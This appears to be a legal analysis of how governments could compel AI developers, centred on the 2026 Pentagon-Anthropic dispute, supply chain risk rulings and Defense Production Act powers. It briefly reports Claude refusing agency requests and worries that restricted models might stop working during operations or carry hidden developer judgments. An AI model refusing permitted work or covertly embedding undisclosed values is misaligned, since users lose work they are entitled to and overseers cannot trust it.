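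Data centres abroad are even harder to seize. American companies were planning to build them in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The president could order an American company to shut down a cluster in Abu Dhabi, but American officials could not enter the building without permission from the local government, which might have its own plans for the chips.

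In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to gain power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. It did not take ownership, and the factories kept running. China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which finished a large share of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries faced shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

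### Europe and China

The EU Chips Act of 2023 contains a limited version of the rated order. If a severe chip shortage threatens critical sectors, the EU's member governments can declare a crisis on a proposal from the European Commission. As a last resort, the Commission can then require certain chipmakers to fill orders for crisis goods first, at a fair and reasonable price. This duty applies mainly to companies that sought a special status under the law or accepted the duty as a condition of public funding. The Act gives the Commission no power over AI models or existing data centres.

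China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since July 2010, is much broader. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can decide to mobilise when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat. Authorities may then requisition civilian facilities, transport, sites and other materials if state reserves cannot meet the need in time, and owners must comply. The state has to return what it can after use and compensate direct losses. A data centre appears to fit this wording easily, but model weights raise the same doubt as in American law.

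The larger difference is that the Chinese law imposes a duty of defence service on most men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55. The work can include maintaining communications and supporting the armed forces. The government could therefore order a Chinese engineer who resigned from a requisitioned developer to return to work.

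## Early 2026: the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The February 2026 confrontation between the Pentagon and Anthropic began with two clauses in a contract, whereas in most scenarios from 2024 and 2025 the government moves against AI developers because of a war or a frightening leap in capability. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove the clauses, but blacklisted Anthropic instead. As a result, the courts have spent much of 2026 on two other laws.

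### Two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

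Anthropic gave military customers looser terms than it gave other customers, allowing them to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. But the terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its own targets.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two restrictions. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores.

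In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

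Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each restriction. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he said the law had fallen behind. Agencies can already buy data about Americans from commercial brokers, for example, and even if they promised to use Claude only lawfully, they could have it combine that data into detailed profiles of millions of people.

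The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, decides how the armed forces operate within the law. Hegseth said the department would not use "AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Amodei, complained that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. An officer in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for that call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operational decisions.

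Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree. Most customers would have ended the dispute by switching.

### The Friday deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday, February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept "all lawful uses".

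If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to designate the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

On Thursday Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. He said he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make the company comply if it was unhelpful during those months, with civil and criminal consequences.

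A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, although Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Neither man's post mentioned the Defense Production Act.

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, though most had done so only for unclassified work.

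The paperwork for the designation came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page justification dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received official notice, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

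### The supply chain laws

A supply chain risk designation is meant to keep dangerous products out of government systems. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, traces the older law to a breach in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks. Congress wrote the newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, for agencies across the government.

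| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the government may exclude | Suppliers to national security systems | Suppliers to the agency, including subcontractors on its work |
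| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result by December 2026 | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Both laws require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither covers everything that Hegseth announced. Under his announcement, a company that sold aircraft to the military would have had to stop using Claude even for payroll, which had nothing to do with those aircraft.

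In his justification, Michael first cited the contract terms and the "approval role" he believed Anthropic wanted. He then complained that the company had dealt with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during combat.

The government later backed away from much of that last claim. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government still argued that the company might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into the next model before delivering it. This worry is harder to dismiss, because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned in training. But the government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's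 model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, where challenges under the 2018 law must be filed. In the first rulings, Lin temporarily blocked the older designation and both public orders on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military AI purchases during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They also acknowledged "novel and difficult questions", as the law firm Jones Walker noted.

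On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. The restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and raised its security clearances, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. She also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalties took effect, and that it did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier.

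Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, had supported the government in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over how the military lawfully uses it.

The D.C. Circuit took roughly that view on September 25, when it upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for its views on regulating AI, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that he took seriously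 the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

Much of the decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and required no bad motive. The question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

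The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement between the courts. One law refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product and the other to "an adversary" who might "subvert" one, and an American company with a disputed contract fits the first description much more easily. Before the D.C. Circuit ruled, the government had argued that the two designations were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

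The courts also read the same events differently. Katsas noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. Lin had examined Claude's refusal of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began after an Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor, and Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

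Lin probably had stronger evidence of punishment than Katsas did, because her case included the ban on all commercial activity. A department that merely distrusted Claude would have no reason to restrict what its suppliers used for payroll. Katsas reviewed a narrower exclusion, which was easier to explain as a purchasing decision.

As a result, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, while Lin's judgment blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott by contractors. The government appealed against her March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

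On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

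### Priority access

Hegseth never wrote his threat down as an order under the Act, so nobody can be sure what he would have demanded. The day after the meeting, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legality of a demand depends on what it is. Title I might let the government make Anthropic put government orders first (degree 2 on the five-degree scale), supply the same model without the usage restrictions (degree 3), or retrain the model (degree 4).

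The statutory text very clearly supports the government on priority access. The president may require that defence contracts and orders "take priority over performance under any other contract or order". Rozenshtein considers this power well established, including for software. Anthropic's best objection would have been a practical one, such as a delivery date it could not meet.

Such an order would have been nearly useless to Hegseth, though. The Pentagon already had access to Claude, and no one had suggested that the service was too slow. A normal rated order follows the seller's regular terms, so both restrictions would still have applied.

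### The same model without the restrictions

Rozenshtein thought this was the most likely demand. The government's best argument starts from the fact that removing a contract clause would not change the model's weights or abilities. The Act lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by any company capable of performing them, and Anthropic was plainly capable of supplying a model it already supplied.

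Commerce's rules are an obstacle because they let a company refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Commerce could direct the company to accept the order anyway, or the government could instead use the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. If "upon such conditions" covers terms of use, the president could allocate Claude to the Pentagon on condition that the two restrictions did not apply.

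Anthropic's best reply is that the restrictions are part of what it sells. Claude without them would be a different product, just as an insurance policy without its exclusions is a different policy. Anthropic did not offer any customer a version of Claude that they were allowed to use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so it could rely on the rule that lets a company refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

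The company could also read "conditions" more narrowly. The allocation power is mainly for distributing things in short supply, as when the government rationed aluminium and copper during the Korean War. On that view, its conditions could set who gets how much and for what purpose, but could not rewrite a seller's contract.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agreed, but thought the broad allocation language arguably favoured the government. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the designation, so he had no obvious bias towards the government.

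In the lawsuits since then, each side has established a point that would help the other in a case under the Act. In California, Anthropic proved that its military usage policy was purely contractual and that it could not enforce the policy through the model, which helps the government argue that Claude without the policy is the same product. In Washington, the Pentagon persuaded the court that Anthropic's restrictions threatened how Claude would function, which helps Anthropic argue that an unrestricted Claude is a different product.

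The negotiations also provide evidence for both sides. Anthropic had been willing to give up most of its restrictions, which shows that its terms were open to bargaining. But it had kept these two throughout its work for the Pentagon, so it is hard to argue that they weren't regular terms.

The government probably had a slightly better case than Anthropic, provided that Commerce first issued a directive removing the company's grounds for refusal. Bringing the case would have been risky, because a loss would have set a precedent for every other developer.

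### Forced retraining

Removing the clauses might not have been enough. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom, and Claude Gov may have kept some of that training. If it had refused to help with mass surveillance, the Pentagon would have needed a model trained differently.

The Act's text gives the government some support for this demand. Its definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology, and retraining a model is a kind of development. The word "capable" also supports the demand, since nobody is more capable of retraining Claude than Anthropic.

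Anthropic would again reply that the order was for "an item not supplied", and the phrase fits much better this time. Lin found that Anthropic cannot update Claude as it might update ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace it completely. Baker's call for Congress to explicitly authorise such orders also supports the company, as does the major questions doctrine. An order to change what a model will say also raises a First Amendment question.

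The government's best answer is probably Claude Gov. Anthropic had already made these models specially for national security customers, so the Pentagon could argue that the company supplies custom models as a service and that this would be one more. Anthropic could respond that making one kind of custom model does not mean it has agreed to make a very different kind. A court would have to decide how far a company's custom work extends, and the Act gives very little guidance on that.

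Anthropic's engineers could also resign rather than do the work, and some of them probably joined the company because of the principles they would have to train out of the model. The government would have been more likely to lose on this demand than on the other two.

### The Apple cases

The closest American precedent for ordering a technology company to weaken its product comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their existing authority.

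There were two main cases, which people often confuse. The first was in California, where the FBI had the phone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino in December 2015. It wanted Apple to write a version of its operating system that would let agents guess the passcode any number of times without the phone erasing its data. In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help. Apple objected, estimating that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The FBI then got into the phone with outside help and dropped the request, so no higher court ruled on the order.

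The other case, in New York, concerned a drug dealer's phone that ran an older operating system. Apple knew how to extract data from such phones and had done so for investigators dozens of times. The magistrate judge still refused to issue the order, because the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". That case also ended without an appeal ruling, after somebody supplied the passcode.

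Rozenshtein uses the New York decision to suggest that courts may be reluctant to force a company to build something at odds with its product. The decision is weaker support for this than it appears, because Apple would not have had to build anything for the New York phone. In a separate case where Apple would have had to, the judge initially sided with the government.

The Defense Production Act would also give the government a stronger legal basis than the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in the powers of courts and gives nobody a general power to make companies produce things. Title I of the Defense Production Act grants that power for defence orders. The New York judge's main objection was that Congress had not granted the authority. This would be much harder to argue against a priority order, though it would still have some force against an order to retrain a model.

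The FBI had to persuade a judge before Apple had any duty to act, whereas under Title I the duty begins when the order arrives, and wilful refusal is a crime. Bullock expected that a company in Anthropic's position would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts sometimes grant within days.

The comparison helps Anthropic more on the question of scale. The FBI wanted software for particular phones, although Apple feared many more requests would follow. A retrained Claude could work on thousands of tasks at once, in places no judge would ever hear about. A court uneasy about unlocking one suspect's phone might be much more uneasy about forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude.

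### Both a risk and essential

Rozenshtein and Lin both found Hegseth's two threats hard to reconcile, since the Pentagon should not want a product from a company that might endanger national security, or ban a product that is essential.

The threats are easier to reconcile if "risk" means the risk that a supplier will refuse. Suppose a hospital depends on a drug whose only maker keeps threatening to limit its use. The drug is essential and the maker is a risk, so the hospital might sensibly try to compel deliveries while looking for another supplier. The D.C. Circuit's majority had roughly this kind of risk in mind.

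That reasoning fails if "risk" means sabotage, because it would be reckless to order a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military or to build it a new model. Michael's memorandum made both accusations, but the government's conduct doesn't fit the sabotage accusation well. Hegseth wanted Anthropic's services for up to six more months, though this is weak evidence because a customer who has lost faith in a supplier may still need time to replace it. Michael's "very close" email is stronger evidence, since a new contract would have kept Claude in the Pentagon's systems indefinitely.

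The government's argument in court is even harder to reconcile with the ultimatum. On February 24 Hegseth offered to spare Anthropic the designation if it accepted "all lawful uses". The government later told Lin that it feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. If that was the real concern, accepting those terms would not have removed it.

By April the government was also discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

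Hegseth had weakened the claim that Claude was essential by telling Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI weakened it further by signing up with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. A basic Title I order could probably survive this, because the president need only find it "necessary or appropriate" for national defence. An allocation would be harder to defend, because Commerce's rules make allocation a last resort and a court might ask why the Pentagon could not use another company's model.

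The Pentagon's victory in the D.C. Circuit could make a later order against Anthropic harder to justify. The Pentagon persuaded judges that Claude threatened national security, so it would have to explain why the national defence now required Claude. It could reply that the danger came from the restrictions on Claude, which the order would remove.

### What the ultimatum left open

Because Hegseth never issued an order, no court has interpreted "upon such conditions" or "an item not supplied" in a dispute over an AI model. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not settle what these phrases mean, because it concerns whom the Pentagon may refuse to buy from. Under the designation, Anthropic lost a customer but kept its restrictions, which an order under Title I would have removed.

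Whether a court could act in time is also uncertain and may depend on the demand. Retraining takes long enough for a judge to hear both sides before the new model exists, but an order striking out a clause could take effect the same day. If a court later restored the restriction on surveillance, the Pentagon would still know whatever it had learned in the meantime, and Anthropic could not check whether anyone had used the model for surveillance.

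The episode also did not test the Act's penalties. Apart from the risk of prison for executives, these look mild compared with what Anthropic faced under the designation. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures announced in February and March would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. For a developer with many customers among defence contractors, the threat to stop buying may be more frightening than the Act's penalties, and it comes without the price protection and legal immunity that the Act gives to companies that obey.

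## The constitutional limits after the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling

On February 20, 2026, four days before Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, the Supreme Court ruled against President Trump in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a tariff case about a different emergency law. A court that hears a challenge to an order against an AI developer will probably start from this ruling, because it is the justices' latest view of how broadly a president can read an old emergency law.

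### The tariff ruling

The case concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which gives the president nine powers over property in which a foreigner has an interest, such as the power to block, regulate, "direct and compel" or prohibit its importation. In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on goods from almost every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods was at one point 145 percent. None of the nine powers mentions taxes, so the government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the law. The justices had to decide whether a power to regulate imports includes a power to tax them.

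The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson. He observed that the government could not name any law in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. He added that when Congress gives a president tariff powers, it does so clearly and sets limits, and that no president had found a tariff power in this law in nearly fifty years.

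Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear words from Congress, in a part of the opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined. Kagan, with Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) notes that parts of an opinion without a majority do not bind other courts. Rozenshtein wrote five days after the decision that the Court had used the doctrine to strike down the tariffs, but only three justices did.

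In the same part, Roberts rejected the government's two proposed exceptions to the doctrine. He answered the first, for emergency laws, with Jackson's warning in the steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He thought the second, for foreign affairs, made little sense for tariffs because a president has no peacetime tariff power of his own. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, argued that the Court had never applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs law and should not begin now.

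### What it means for other emergency laws

*Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) suggests that the decision may reshape powers well beyond trade. The effect will probably depend on the wording of each law. The industrial mobilisation law expressly lets a president take possession of a plant, so the ruling barely affects that power. It poses a greater threat to the further claim that model weights are a "product" under that law. It would also weaken the case for extending the Communications Act's power over wire facilities to a data centre's chips.

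The ruling leaves most of the 1977 law intact. The Supreme Court declined to set the outer limits of the power over imports, and the words "direct and compel" remain in the text. But if a president used those words to take an American developer's model weights, arguing that foreign-made chips had created the threat, he or she would be claiming a power that no earlier president had found in the law, as happened with the tariffs.

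The majority also rejected the government's argument that a law allowing a president to ban imports must also allow the milder step of taxing them. The Court answered that tariffs differ from the listed powers "in kind, not degree". A government might similarly argue that if it can take all of Northmoor's computing time, it can take a little of it without its ban on hacking. Northmoor could reply that rewriting its terms is a different kind of power, which Congress has to grant separately.

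### Why the Defense Production Act may fare better

Title I of the Defense Production Act would give the government a much better text. It lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of orders, so the government would not have to infer compulsion from a general verb. The majority in the tariff case also contrasted the 1977 law with a 1962 trade law that lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary", wording it called sweeping. Title I has almost the same phrase. Officials have issued priority orders since the Korean War, so nobody could call that power newly discovered.

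The votes also look better for the government. Of the justices who decided the tariff case, the three dissenters might well not apply the major questions doctrine to a defence order at all. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson do not rely on the doctrine, and Gorsuch complained that they had read broad wording generously in earlier cases, such as the one on cancelling student debt. Only the other three, including Gorsuch, would insist on especially clear words, and even he accepted that the doctrine may have less force where a president has constitutional powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces. An order for a military model is closer to that power than a tariff is, although *Youngstown* limits how far that power reaches into domestic industry.

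These advantages shrink when the order is an unusual one. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh disagreed about the tariffs but worked through the same four clues to whether Congress had clearly granted the power. Here is how the clues might apply to an order to retrain Northmoor's model so that it helps with hacking:

- Is the power new? Yes. No president is known to have used Title I to change what a model will do.
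- How have officials read the law before? Two agencies have claimed that companies must make products they do not normally sell, but Commerce's rules let a company refuse.
- Does the decision match the officials' expertise? Yes, since the Pentagon knows what it needs in a cyberattack.
- Is the wording obscure? No, because the sentence is the core of Title I. But it is also very general, and Gorsuch does not think general words can grant an extraordinary power.

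The size of the order also matters. *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward 2025) notes that about $50 billion was enough to trigger the major questions doctrine in one case and that the Court called roughly $500 billion "staggering", but it warns that a dollar threshold is an oversimplification. A priority order for time on one model would cost far less than these amounts. Taking a leading developer's weights might not, and its political importance would be hard to deny.

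Ward, who heads an industrial base division at the Pentagon, worries mainly about delay, and imagines arms makers suing over priority orders in 2027 while mobilisation waits for the courts. This seems too pessimistic, because a lawsuit does not by itself suspend a priority order. Ward proposes that the Pentagon tell Congress which orders it expects to need and that Congress spell them out. That would be more useful for orders about AI models, where the statutory text is least clear.

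### Paying for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause lets the government take private property for public use but requires it to pay "just compensation". An owner who can sue for that money afterwards usually cannot use the clause to stop the taking. To stop the seizure, the owner has to argue that no law authorised it, as the steel companies did.

Northmoor's weights would probably count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company's trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, because a secret's value comes from the owner's right to keep others out. By that reasoning, the government takes property when it copies the weights, even though Northmoor still has the original. Under the same case, Commerce might owe Northmoor money if it promised to keep the company's reported test results secret and then published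 them.

The main precedent on temporary control of a business is *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951). In May 1943 the government took over coal mines to avert a national strike, and it held Pewee's until October. The company's managers went on running the mine as government agents. Pewee sued for its losses and won $2,241.26, the part caused by the government's handling of a labour dispute. The Supreme Court upheld the award by five votes to four. Justice Black, writing for four of the five, thought that a government running a business must bear the business's losses like any other operator. Justice Reed, the fifth vote, would have made the government pay only for losses that its own orders caused.

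The difference would matter a great deal to an AI developer. Suppose Northmoor is losing $50 million a month because of its training spending when officials take control for six months, and their orders add another $10 million a month to the losses. The government would owe $360 million on Black's view and $60 million on Reed's.

#### Three months without chips

Now say that the government seizes only the 5,000 chips that Northmoor leases, and keeps them for 90 days. That is 10.8 million chip-hours. Northmoor's lease sets the price at $2 an hour, but replacements cost $3.50. If Northmoor no longer owes rent for the period, it can claim the difference:

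10.8 million × ($3.50 − $2.00) = $16.2 million

The government would reply that its own chip purchases caused the entire price increase. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to compensate a tugboat owner for a rise in value that its own wartime demand had caused. If the government is right about the cause, Northmoor would recover none of the $16.2 million it claims.

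Northmoor's largest loss might be the sales it missed because its next model came out late. Courts usually refuse to award compensation for such losses. *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) is a partial exception. The Army had taken over a laundry for more than three years, and the Court required the government to pay for the loss of its customer routes. A developer might be able to use that case if it had to shut down its service, but probably not if it could keep serving its customers from other chips.

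All of this assumes that the government seizes the chips. If the Pentagon instead gets them by placing a rated order with the cloud company, the *Omnia* rule applies again and Northmoor probably receives nothing. The government therefore has a financial reason to prefer rated orders.

#### A copy of the weights

Weights are harder to price because nobody sells unrestricted copies of a leading developer's best model. Courts normally ask what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller, and they measure what the owner lost, not what the government gained. Without a market price, a judge would need a substitute. The figures below are invented to show how much the compensation depends on the valuation method.

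| Method | Assumptions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the model again | $140 million for compute, $260 million for staff, data and failed runs | $400 million |
| Price of a restricted licence | A cloud partner paid this for a copy with usage restrictions | $250 million |
| Lost profit if the copy stays in the Pentagon | 10 percent of $600 million a year, for 18 months | $90 million |
| Lost profit if rivals obtain the copy | All of that profit, for 18 months | $900 million |

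The licence fee is probably the best starting point, since it is the only figure a real buyer agreed to. Northmoor would ask for more because the Pentagon's copy comes without restrictions. The last two rows differ tenfold depending only on whether the government keeps the copy safe, and a court valuing the weights on the day of the taking would have to guess whether it would.

### Training as speech

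Northmoor might object that a retrained model would express values the company rejects. The First Amendment protects both people and companies from having to convey a message they disagree with, but it is uncertain whether training a model is expression.

The closest Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies could moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a platform can be expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A developer that decides what its model will and won't say seems to do something similar. But several justices had doubts about automated decisions. Justice Barrett asked whether anyone has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners leave the decision to an AI tool. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled.

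Scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment covers AI output. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that it covers much of what AI models produce, partly because of the developers' choices and partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib, also a law professor, argued in 2024 that these outputs are nobody's speech, because a developer does not know what its model will produce and may well disagree with it.

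Salib's point is strong for a single answer to a single user. It is weaker for training, especially when a company writes down the principles it wants a model to follow, as Anthropic does, because such a document looks quite like an editorial policy. But not everything in training expresses an opinion. A model's refusal to break into computer systems may be closer to a safety feature than to a political statement, and an order to remove that refusal would be easier to defend than an order to make the model praise the president.

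Two other precedents suggest that the First Amendment protects a developer more against an order to retrain its model than against an order to drop a contract clause. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court unanimously upheld a law that pressed universities to admit military recruiters on the same terms as other employers. The law governed what law schools did, and nobody would mistake a recruiter's words for a school's. An order to give the Pentagon the existing model without the clause is fairly similar. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with messages she objected to. An order to build a new model is closer to this case.

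The government would answer that only its own staff would use the retrained model, so nobody would take its output as Northmoor's speech. Even if the First Amendment applied, the government could win by proving a pressing need that it could not meet less intrusively. That would be hard to prove if another developer was offering a suitable model.

### Researchers who refuse

The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude, protects people, not companies. Northmoor cannot use it to refuse an order, but its engineers can use it if the government tries to stop them from leaving. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in practice let prosecutors punish workers for quitting while they owed their employer money. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), it defined involuntary servitude as work compelled by force or law, or by the threat of either.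 A threat to imprison an engineer for resigning would fit that definition, but a very large bonus for staying would not.

The Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude has an exception for duties that citizens owe the state. The Supreme Court upheld the military draft in 1918, so Congress could probably draft engineers into the military and assign them to work on an AI model. Its power to draft civilian workers is less certain. Roosevelt asked for a civilian labour draft in 1944, but Congress never enacted one, even though millions of soldiers were overseas.

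Ordinary employment law also favours the engineers. Most American employees can resign whenever they like, and courts do not order people to keep working under a contract, though they sometimes award damages for breaking one. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

Foreign researchers are in a weaker position. Someone on an H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled workers, normally has at most 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. That deadline might keep some of them at a seized company even without an order to stay.

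Resignations could give Northmoor a defence. The Act punishes only wilful disobedience, and the company could say it no longer had anyone who could do the work. That argument would be less convincing if its executives had organised the walkout.

### Findings, hearings and motives

Judges may be unwilling to look closely at a president's finding that a Title I order serves national defence. *Webster v. Doe* (1988) concerned a law that let the director of the CIA dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable. The Supreme Court held that this wording gave judges no standard for reviewing the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to federal agencies. Judges could still hear a claim that the dismissal violated the Constitution. Title I also uses "shall deem", so Northmoor would do better to argue that the government was punishing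 its speech than that the Pentagon did not need its model.

Courts are less deferential about what a law means. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Ward points out that this exposes Commerce's rules on priority orders to challenge. If Commerce decided that "materials" include model weights, a judge could consider that view but would have to decide the question independently.

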